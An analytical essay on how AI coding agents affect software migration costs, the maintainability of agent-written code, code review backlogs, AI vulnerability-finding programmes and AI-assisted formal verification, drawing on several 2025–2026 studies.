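Attempts to replace legacy systems before AI mostly failed for reasons other than slow coding, such as vague requirements or a rushed launch. In migrations so far, however, AI agents have also documented old code, built tests and run comparisons, and a lack of this work contributed to several of the earlier failures. Those failures are therefore weaker evidence that AI can do little to help than they would be if AI only wrote code faster.

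The $10 million example gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that AI cuts the coding cost to $0.3 million, as before, and also halves the cost of working out the rules and of testing, from $2 million to $1 million each. These savings are guesses, though the reported cases make them plausible for a system that suits AI. The other two costs stay at $2 million for moving the data and $1 million for training and the switch:

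| What AI makes cheaper | Total cost | Years until the savings cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | 10 |
| Coding | $7.3 million | 7.3 |
| Coding, recovering the rules and testing | $5.3 million | 5.3 |

In the last row, data and the switch account for $3 million of the remaining $5.3 million. Halving those two costs would save $1.5 million, while halving the coding cost again would save only $150,000. Further progress in coding would therefore save this agency little, but the agency would already have a much better case for replacing the system than before AI.

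Before accepting a new program, the people responsible for the system still have to review how it differs from the old one and decide which differences are faults. If the new program calculates a pension three pence higher than the old one, it might have rounded wrongly or corrected an old error. An agent can explain how the difference arises, but a pension authority can't let it decide what the law requires. The authority may also have to tell pensioners, auditors and other departments about the change.

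The data raises similar questions. An agent could quickly find every record with a birth date of 1 January 1900 and flag that there are suspiciously many, but finding the real dates might mean writing to thousands of people. Switching to the new system also takes a minimum amount of time, however fast anyone works. If the system runs special processes at the end of the tax year, staff can't be sure they work until the system has been through a year-end, unless they can simulate one convincingly.

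Anthropic now tells customers much the same in two documents. *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says agents can finish the work in months, "but change management still sets the pace." *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* lists planning, review, testing and deployment as stages that still move at human speed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in claiming that its agents are fast, but less in warning that customers may have to wait for the benefit. Both documents are still sales material, though, and the playbook goes on to recommend using agents more in those slower stages.

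Organisations can change some of this. A committee that approves releases once a month could meet every week, and a migration can proceed one module at a time so that staff don't have to accept the whole system at once. AI makes gradual migration easier because an agent can write the temporary code that connects the old and new parts in an afternoon, and staff are unlikely to mind discarding it later.

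The knowledge problem is harder to judge. Naur thought that nobody could rebuild the understanding behind a program from its documentation alone. Mistral's agents didn't have to rebuild all of it to get matching numbers, because they could get the right answer from the old program whenever they needed one. Once the operator retires the Fortran version, that won't be possible. An engineer who then wants to add something new, such as a different kind of reservoir, will have no old result to compare with and will have to understand C++ that agents wrote.

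## Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

That engineer can't ask the people who wrote the C++ what they meant, and many companies may soon own a lot of code like it. In the upkeep model, a team that codes twice as fast eventually falls behind a slower one if its code needs twice as much upkeep. Several research groups have tried to find out whether AI-written code needs more upkeep. Some gave agents or developers the same task on two versions of a program, one written by people and one with AI. Others followed real projects after they adopted AI tools.

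### Agents extending agent code

Agents usually get different work from people, so comparing the files each wrote would be misleading. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a method called CodeThread. The researchers start from a real issue that an open-source project's developers have already solved. They empty the functions concerned, leaving only the names and inputs, and ask an agent to fill them in. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests for the program's existing behaviour and doesn't already solve the issue. The agent then tackles the issue twice, once with the developers' original functions and once with its own.

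The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all from 2025 and early 2026. On four benchmarks, they solved fewer issues on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, more in three and the same number in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, 13.1 percentage points (from about 45% to 32%), on SWE-bench Pro, where issues often require changes to several files.

Some of these comparisons include very few tasks. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench, a set of feature requests, comes from two tasks out of 16. The total over the 406 tasks that all four models share is more reliable. The models solved about 51% of them on human code and 46% on agent code, a gap of 5.5 points, though GPT-5 solved 187 on each.

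Success fell by an average of 8.2 points on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes. Refactoring depends heavily on how the existing code is arranged, so poor structure should affect it most. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better at them on agent-written code.

Standard measures of complexity do not explain the gap. One counts the separate paths through a function, and another adds a penalty for nesting. Agent code that was more complex than the human version on these measures was no more likely to make the next task fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handles bad input or errors. Among tasks where the two versions led to different outcomes, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change.

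Suppose a function in the help-desk program looks up the date when a hidden ticket should reappear. The developers' version stops with an error if the date is missing, while the agent's version returns nothing. Both pass the tests, because every test ticket has a date. Later, someone asks for a list of faulty tickets. An agent that builds the list by catching those errors will succeed with the first version and fail with the second.

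Differences like this explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had another AI model trace the failures, and it linked only about a fifth of them to a change in error handling. They have not isolated the cause of most of the others.

Familiarity with the human code could also explain some of the gap. That code is public, so the models may have been trained on it and on the developers' eventual fix. An agent that had partly memorized the fix would do better with the original functions even if the AI versions were just as well written.

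Each model tried each version only once, so some individual results were due to luck. Across all the tasks, including those the models don't share, there were 454 cases where only one version led to success. It was the human version in about 292 of them and the agent version in 162. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce such a large gap, but agent code was the better starting point in more than a third of these cases.

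### When the earlier work is broken

CodeThread discards agent code that fails its tests. In practice, a faulty change can go undetected, and the next change then builds on it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which uses 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. After the first task, an agent does each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agent never sees the tests that determine whether it succeeded.

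Pan and colleagues collected 1,996 pairs of results by running five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents solved 5.6 points fewer new tasks when they built on their own changes (confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), almost the same as the overall gap in CodeThread. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap.

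The gap grows to 14.0 points if the tests from all earlier tasks also have to pass. It depends almost entirely on the state of the code that the agent inherits from itself:

| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
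| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

The pairs in the top row account for over nine-tenths of the 5.6-point gap. There is no disadvantage in the middle row, even when Pan and colleagues exclude the few tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved.

"Fails some earlier tests" often means that the agent never finished an earlier task. This is always the case on the second task, where the only earlier tests are those for the first. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task. The developers' version then contains a feature that the agent's version lacks, so the next task is understandably harder. Part of the 14-point gap also comes from the scoring, because an agent that inherits a failing test, and isn't asked to repair it, gets no credit for solving only the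 new task.

Agents can also copy their own mistakes. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and so failed the hidden tests. Its next task needed something similar in another part of the program, so it reused the faulty method and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' code, it handled the text correctly and passed.

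### Do the two studies disagree?

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain seem to disagree about agent code that passes its tests. In CodeThread, such code still reduces later success by about five points, while in SWE-Maintain it causes no measurable reduction. But the uncertainty in SWE-Maintain means a reduction is still possible. For the new task alone, the estimated loss is 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1. Pan and colleagues emphasise the stricter measure, which requires all tests to pass. On that measure, their interval excludes a loss of more than about one point.

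The tasks also differ in size. Half of the projects in SWE-Maintain have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' typical change affected 17 lines in one file. Poor structure can't do much harm when projects and changes are that small. CodeThread's largest losses came on SWE-bench Pro, which has bigger changes. In SWE-Maintain, the agents that passed all their earlier tests also tended to have easier tasks. When the work started from developers' code, the success rate was 54.3% on those agents' tasks, compared with 23.7% on the tasks of agents that had failed some earlier tests.

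Both studies can judge whether code works only by whether it passes the tests someone wrote. In another SWE-Maintain example, an agent had to make a scheduling program run on Python 3. The developers had fixed the problem for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines its task exercised. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later additions to the file relied on the developers' general fix, and the agent's version then failed eight of ten tests with errors unrelated to the new task.

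Most of the difficulty that agents create for later agents seems to come from work that is plainly broken or unfinished. A team can prevent much of it by keeping the tests from each task and running them after every later change, as Pan and colleagues recommend. Working code may have a smaller effect, perhaps zero to five points, and some of that comes from behaviour nobody tested.

### Passing tests and being good enough to merge

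METR found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged, according to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter about AI engineering. For the help-desk button, a maintainer might object that the agent wrote its own time zone code when the project already had some. The button would work, but both pieces of code would need updating whenever time zone rules change.

FrontierCode is meant to measure this. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects for the first version, released in June 2026, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also decided what made a change acceptable in their project. Grading combines tests with a rubric, a list of requirements that are each worth some of the marks.

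Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. Models do much better on Vals AI's migration benchmark, which uses only tests to score code, but its tasks are very different.

A score of 49% does not mean that maintainers would reject half of the working changes, because FrontierCode's tasks are hard and models lose some marks on changes that don't work. The score also may not be the share of changes that were acceptable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that in version 1.1, an attempt that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and other attempts get marks according to the rubric. If version 2.0 works the same way, a model could score 49% by writing perfect changes 49% of the time, or by writing acceptable changes 70% of the time and earning 70% of the marks for each.

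Code that a maintainer rejects never has to be maintained, so a low score also doesn't necessarily mean more maintenance work. Code that works but isn't acceptable to maintainers adds to that work mainly where reviewers are too busy to reject it or where nobody reviews it.

### Developers extending AI-assisted code

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both gave the later tasks to agents, whereas *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) gave them to people, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application. About half of them used AI, most often GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of the finished versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

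The median developer took 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on code written without AI. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the result does not establish an advantage for AI. The trial had enough people to detect only a large effect reliably. It is therefore good evidence that AI does not make code drastically harder to maintain, but weak evidence about smaller effects. Borg and colleagues also found no clear difference in the quality of the extended code.

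Only a third of the developers due to take part in the second phase finished it. If confusing code made people give up, their difficulties don't appear in the results. Of those who finished, 40 had worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on the other versions, so there is no sign that AI-assisted code made more people quit.

The bigger limitation is that the trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common. The first group of developers mostly wrote their features with AI suggestions and chat, and they probably understood the result. The second group needed a few hours to extend a small program. Neither group had to work on a large program whose design nobody understands, which was Naur's concern.

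### Does tidy code help agents?

If agents do more of the maintenance, the qualities that make code easy for people to change may matter less. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this with six pairs of programs. The programs in each pair did the same thing, but one was much tidier. In three pairs, agents had made a clean program messy, for instance by duplicating logic and merging short functions into long ones. In the other three, agents had cleaned up a messy program.

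Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 attempts in all. Its pass rate was about 91% on tidy code and 92% on messy code. On tidy code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which customers pay for. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Even this saving was inconsistent. Excluding six simple tasks used as a check, there were 27 tasks, and the agent read fewer tokens on the tidy version in 16 of them and more in the other 11. In one program, the cleanup had replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short, clearly named ones, so the agent could search for the right one and read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup had added short functions around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent read 8% more.

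Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser used to define "clean" in the study, so they had little reason to want an unchanged pass rate. But the pass rate was above 90% on both versions, which left almost no room for cleaner code to improve it. Harder tasks, or a long series of changes, might produce a different result.

Together with CodeThread, these results suggest that analyser warnings and complexity scores, a common way to measure maintainability, are poor predictors of whether an agent can make the next change. They may better predict how hard the code is for people to work with, but the trial with people was too small to tell.

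### What happened in real projects

Most studies of real projects have to rely on these measures because public projects don't record how long maintenance takes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months, but the code still had more warnings and was more complex.

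*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used nearly the same method to study coding agents. It counted a project as an adopter from the first pull request an agent submitted, and separated projects that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor from those that had not.

| Study and tool | Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
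| He and colleagues, Cursor | 806 | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agents as the first AI tool | 401 | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agents after an AI editor | 117 | −6% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

The warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so a bigger project has more of both. When He and colleagues adjusted for changes in each project's size in a second analysis, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to 9%. For a given amount of code, then, the projects with Cursor had about as many warnings as the others and were slightly more complex.

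The rise in complexity seems too small to explain why the gain in speed was short-lived. He and colleagues find that projects slow down as complexity grows, as the upkeep model predicts, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the benefit of Cursor, and it rose by only 42%. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain continued in months when people were still editing the settings file, which fits this explanation, although people may also edit the file more when they are busy.

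As in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, some adopters may have been about to build something large, which would have made their projects more complex anyway. A settings file shows only that somebody tried the tool, and developers in the comparison projects may have used ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace. The bottom row of the table seems to be the strongest evidence against agents, since complexity rose by 43% with no increase in the lines added. But complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of it. That group also had only 73 comparison projects.

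A third study, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), counts later changes to files rather than measuring their complexity. It compares 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects at around the same time, following both groups until the end of January 2026. In the first month, the agent-created files received about half as many changes as the human-created files, but the gap had narrowed by the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agent-created files had 9% fewer changes and 36% fewer bug fixes.

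That may not be good news, because Sawada and colleagues did not match the files by purpose, and people may give agents the simpler ones. As the researchers point out, developers may also avoid files they find hard to understand, and some of the files may not be in use. These counts don't distinguish neglected files from reliable ones. The "human" files may also include AI code, since developers who run an agent on their own computer can commit its work under their own name.

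### Is upkeep per unit of code rising?

The AI models of 2025 and early 2026 probably raised upkeep per line of code slightly, perhaps by a tenth. The 9% rise in complexity among Cursor projects supports this estimate, though complexity is a poor guide to effort. CodeThread gives a similar figure. If people had to step in whenever an agent failed, they would handle about 49% of the later tasks on human code and 54% on agent code, which is 11% more. The true increase could also be zero, since Borg and colleagues found no clear difference and agents' files needed fewer bug fixes, and none of the evidence suggests that upkeep per line has doubled.

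A 10% rise would do little harm for a long time. In the earlier example of two teams with ten developers each, the team that codes twice as fast would stay ahead for nearly ten years.

But users want features, and AI often writes more lines for the same feature. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines for the same amount of planned work when they could use AI. If every line also needs 10% more upkeep, each feature needs about 60% more upkeep, and the faster team falls behind after a little over three and a half years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some extra lines need hardly any attention. One developer in the trial by Borg and colleagues used AI to add 10,788 lines for a single feature, but about 90% of them were comments, tests and a ready-made library for styling the page.

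The studies are too short to settle the question. None follows AI-written code for two years, and the worst problems with legacy code tend to appear later. The results also come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Broken changes were the largest problem in SWE-Maintain, and a model that finishes more of its tasks would leave fewer of them.

Agents could also reduce the upkeep left to people by doing more of it themselves. In the projects that Sawada and colleagues studied, people still made 83% of the later changes to files that agents had created. If each feature now needs 60% more upkeep, agents would have to save people nearly two-fifths of that work to return human upkeep time per feature to its old level. A team that has doubled its coding speed would need agents to save about seven-tenths of that work to meet Shore's rule, after subtracting the time people spend checking the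 agents' work.

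## Whether people can review and maintain the added code

People check new code before merging it, when a colleague reads the pull request, and later, when someone reports a fault. Both kinds of work form queues, which AI tools can lengthen even if AI-written code is as good as human code.

### What happens when a queue overflows

An open-source project whose maintainers can review 12 pull requests a week will keep up if 10 arrive each week. If contributors start using agents and send 20 a week, the backlog will grow by 8 a week and reach 416 after a year. If the maintainers review the requests in order, someone who submits one at that point will wait about eight months for an answer.

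Delays grow well before submissions exceed what maintainers can review. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait for a decision is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where μ is the number of reviews the maintainers can do each week and λ is the number of submissions. If μ is 12, a 15% rise in submissions, from 10 to 11.5 a week, quadruples the average wait from half a week to two weeks.

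If submissions arrive faster than maintainers can review them, the backlog keeps growing unless maintainers turn some away, review faster or automate part of the checking. Waiting also creates work because, as Ronacher points out, many pull requests eventually become too out of date to merge, and their creators may have lost interest in fixing them.

Reviews may also take longer. In threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a developer describes a feature that looked simple but came to 50,000 lines of AI-generated code. It seemed to work, but the developer found it much harder to review than the same amount of human-written code. If every review in the example took 20% longer, the maintainers could do only ten a week.

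According to Ronacher, the project Pi automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust, and it sometimes takes a "vacation" from open-source work. This keeps the queue short, but it also shuts out strangers with good fixes. Ronacher counted 2,500 open pull requests at OpenClaw, but only at one point in time, so we can't tell from that count whether the queue was still growing.

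### Who does the extra reviewing

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, tried to measure how AI shifts work onto reviewers. In June 2021, GitHub launched a limited preview of Copilot that officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects written mainly in the supported languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the launch.

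Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the others. Contributors also added 2.4% more commits to each pull request after submitting it, which Xu and colleagues call rework and treat as a sign of technical debt. In the second half of the first year, rework was 4% to 10% above its level just before the launch. But people made these corrections before merging the code, so rework is better evidence of extra work during review than of debt left behind.

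The researchers also sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits they had made before the launch:

| Contributors, by earlier commits | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (the "core") | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped occasional contributors to write more, and that core developers wrote less because they had to review the result. The evidence for the claim about core developers is weak. The confidence interval for the change in their reviews runs from a 1% fall to a 14% rise, and their pull requests did not fall. The study estimates that a core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, but ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164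 commits.

Some of the pattern may come from sorting developers into quarters. Many in the top quarter had an unusually busy year, so they would tend to make fewer commits the next year with or without Copilot, and those in the bottom quarter would tend to make more. Comparing core developers with equally active developers in the other languages would remove this effect, but the published model compares them with everyone in the other languages.

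The study is also about autocomplete, and the researchers could not see which contributors had access to it. A 4% rise in pull requests is unlikely to overwhelm reviewers. In Demirer and colleagues' study, developers raised their pull requests by about 150% with all three generations of tools, so the burden on reviewers could now be far larger than it was in the autocomplete study.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

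Reports of security flaws are a good test of maintenance capacity because they are fairly easy to count and a person must decide whether each one is real. Open-source projects struggled to handle these reports even before their quality improved. In January 2026 curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a flood of AI-generated reports that took up reviewers' time and led to nothing.

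AI models have since become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models find over 85% of the flaws on one academic benchmark, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. But valid reports also add to the review queue, and a real flaw takes longer to deal with than an obvious fake. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues since October 26. Anyone can help with public issues, but attackers can also read them.

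The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models to look for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
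| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a critical review by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen explains that 217 is lower than 629 because it covers only entries with the status "fixed". The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

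The trend also depends on how fixes are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 11,813 new findings since early September but only 15 new fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had recorded 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in September, so by that count maintainers patched another 208, which is still about 57 new findings for every patch.

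These figures make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. More than half of the reports went out after Garrity's September review, which left many maintainers only weeks to respond. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many reported findings duplicated other Anthropic findings. The unpatched flaws may also have done little harm so far, since VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

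Much of the queue is at Anthropic, where five-sixths of the findings have had no outside review. The company says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" them. In October it began offering maintainers a free scanner that lets them do this checking themselves, which moves work from Anthropic's queue to theirs.

Curl's experience suggests how much work that can be. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and they had yet to assess the other nine. The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but they count a bug as real even if it is already known or the project doesn't intend to fix it.

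Severity ratings could help maintainers decide what to read first, but they are little help if nearly everything is rated urgent. Of the findings both rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

Large companies have increased their output of fixes much faster. Microsoft's October 2025 security updates covered 195 flaws, including those in other companies' software, which was its highest monthly total up to then, according to ZDI's *The October 2025 Security Update Review* (2025). Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists 570 fixes in July 2026, 400 in August and 974 in September. The September figure is about five times the October 2025 record.

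Other companies show the same change on a smaller scale. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly updates, according to The Next Web.

So maintenance capacity can grow quickly where there is money for staff and tools. But nobody outside Microsoft knows how many flaws it has found and not yet fixed, so its backlog could be growing too. Its customers also have to test and install the patches, and a company that used to check 200 fixes a month and now gets nearly 1,000 has a new backlog.

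### Paying someone else to maintain it

One reason companies buy software is that the vendor then maintains it. Suppose 500 companies use the same help-desk product and someone finds a flaw that takes a developer a day to fix. The vendor spends one day fixing it and sends everyone an update. If each company had written its own program with the same flaw, they would spend 500 days in total.

AI weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. If an agent writes the fix and a person checks it in an hour, that hour may cost each company much less than a subscription. A private tool also tends to have fewer functions, and so fewer places for a flaw. But someone at each company has to learn that the flaw exists. If a vendor has 500 customers, one of them will probably report it. A company that is the only user of its program has no other users to report the flaw, so it may not find out until it is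 attacked.

The McKinsey and Stack Overflow surveys showed that some companies are building tools anyway, but neither can show who will maintain those tools in three years. The developer at threedots.tech expects that a weekend prototype that becomes popular will need a team of engineers to keep it working.

A fair test would be to follow companies that replaced a software subscription with their own version and count how many were buying again a few years later. If most still ran their own version and spent less on it than the subscription had cost, maintenance would be a weaker reason to buy software than it used to be.

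### Letting AI do the reviewing

The main counterargument is that AI can review code as well as write it. In the earlier example of a project that gets 20 pull requests a week, suppose half are worth merging. An AI reviewer rejects nine of the ten bad ones and, by mistake, one of the ten good ones. That leaves ten for people to read, and the wait falls back to half a week. Losing one good change a week is much less harmful than leaving all the good changes in a queue for eight months.

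The relief lasts only while submissions stay at the same level. If they triple to 60 a week and the AI reviewer still passes half of them, 30 get through and the backlog starts growing again. To keep up as submissions grow, the maintainers would eventually have to merge some changes that no person has read.

Ronacher objects to that because a machine can't take responsibility for what it approves. In his view, whoever is accountable has to understand the code, and a person who approves a pile of machine-reviewed changes every morning is only rubber-stamping them. But people already accept responsibility for code they haven't fully examined. The developer at threedots.tech often doesn't read the code for a program's screens if they look right and work, and saves careful reading for code that could cause an outage. A team that sorts its code this way needs fewer reviews without giving up responsibility.

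Human review isn't a very high standard either. In 2011, volunteers let a serious flaw, Heartbleed, into OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, and nobody noticed for years. An imperfect AI reviewer can still do better than a few overworked people, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Curl's 19 rejected reports suggest that false alarms are still a problem.

### What a proof covers

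Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and then a mathematical proof that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step, so nobody needs to read the proof itself. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

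Until recently, formal verification was far too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run part of a library on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that the program would not fail on any input up to a set size. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed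 and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantee is that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it applies only to 239 points where tests enter the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. It doesn't cover code that those tests never reach or programs that call the libraries in some other way.

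Some of these limits may soon disappear. Most servers and PCs use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Experts guided the AI models in that project, so it still took some scarce human skill.

A harder limit is that a program can be wrong without crashing. A proof that the program never crashes would still be valid if the help-desk button brought a ticket back a day late. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as conflicts with implicit rules about how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

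A proof can rule out a logic bug too if someone first writes down the rule. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, OpenNET reports. Most business software has no such standard. The company would have to state that a hidden ticket reappears at midnight in the client's time zone, and that one client's tickets never stay hidden for more than three days. If nobody remembers the three-day rule, Claude could prove that the program follows every written rule even though it can hide that client's tickets for too long.

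Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck in verification has moved from writing proofs to specifying what the software should do and choosing which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument is consistent with what the other proofs cover. An AI model can also help here by drafting the rules from the code and flagging any that look odd. Someone who knows the clients still has to resolve those, but reading a few pages of rules takes much less time than reading 50,000 lines of code.
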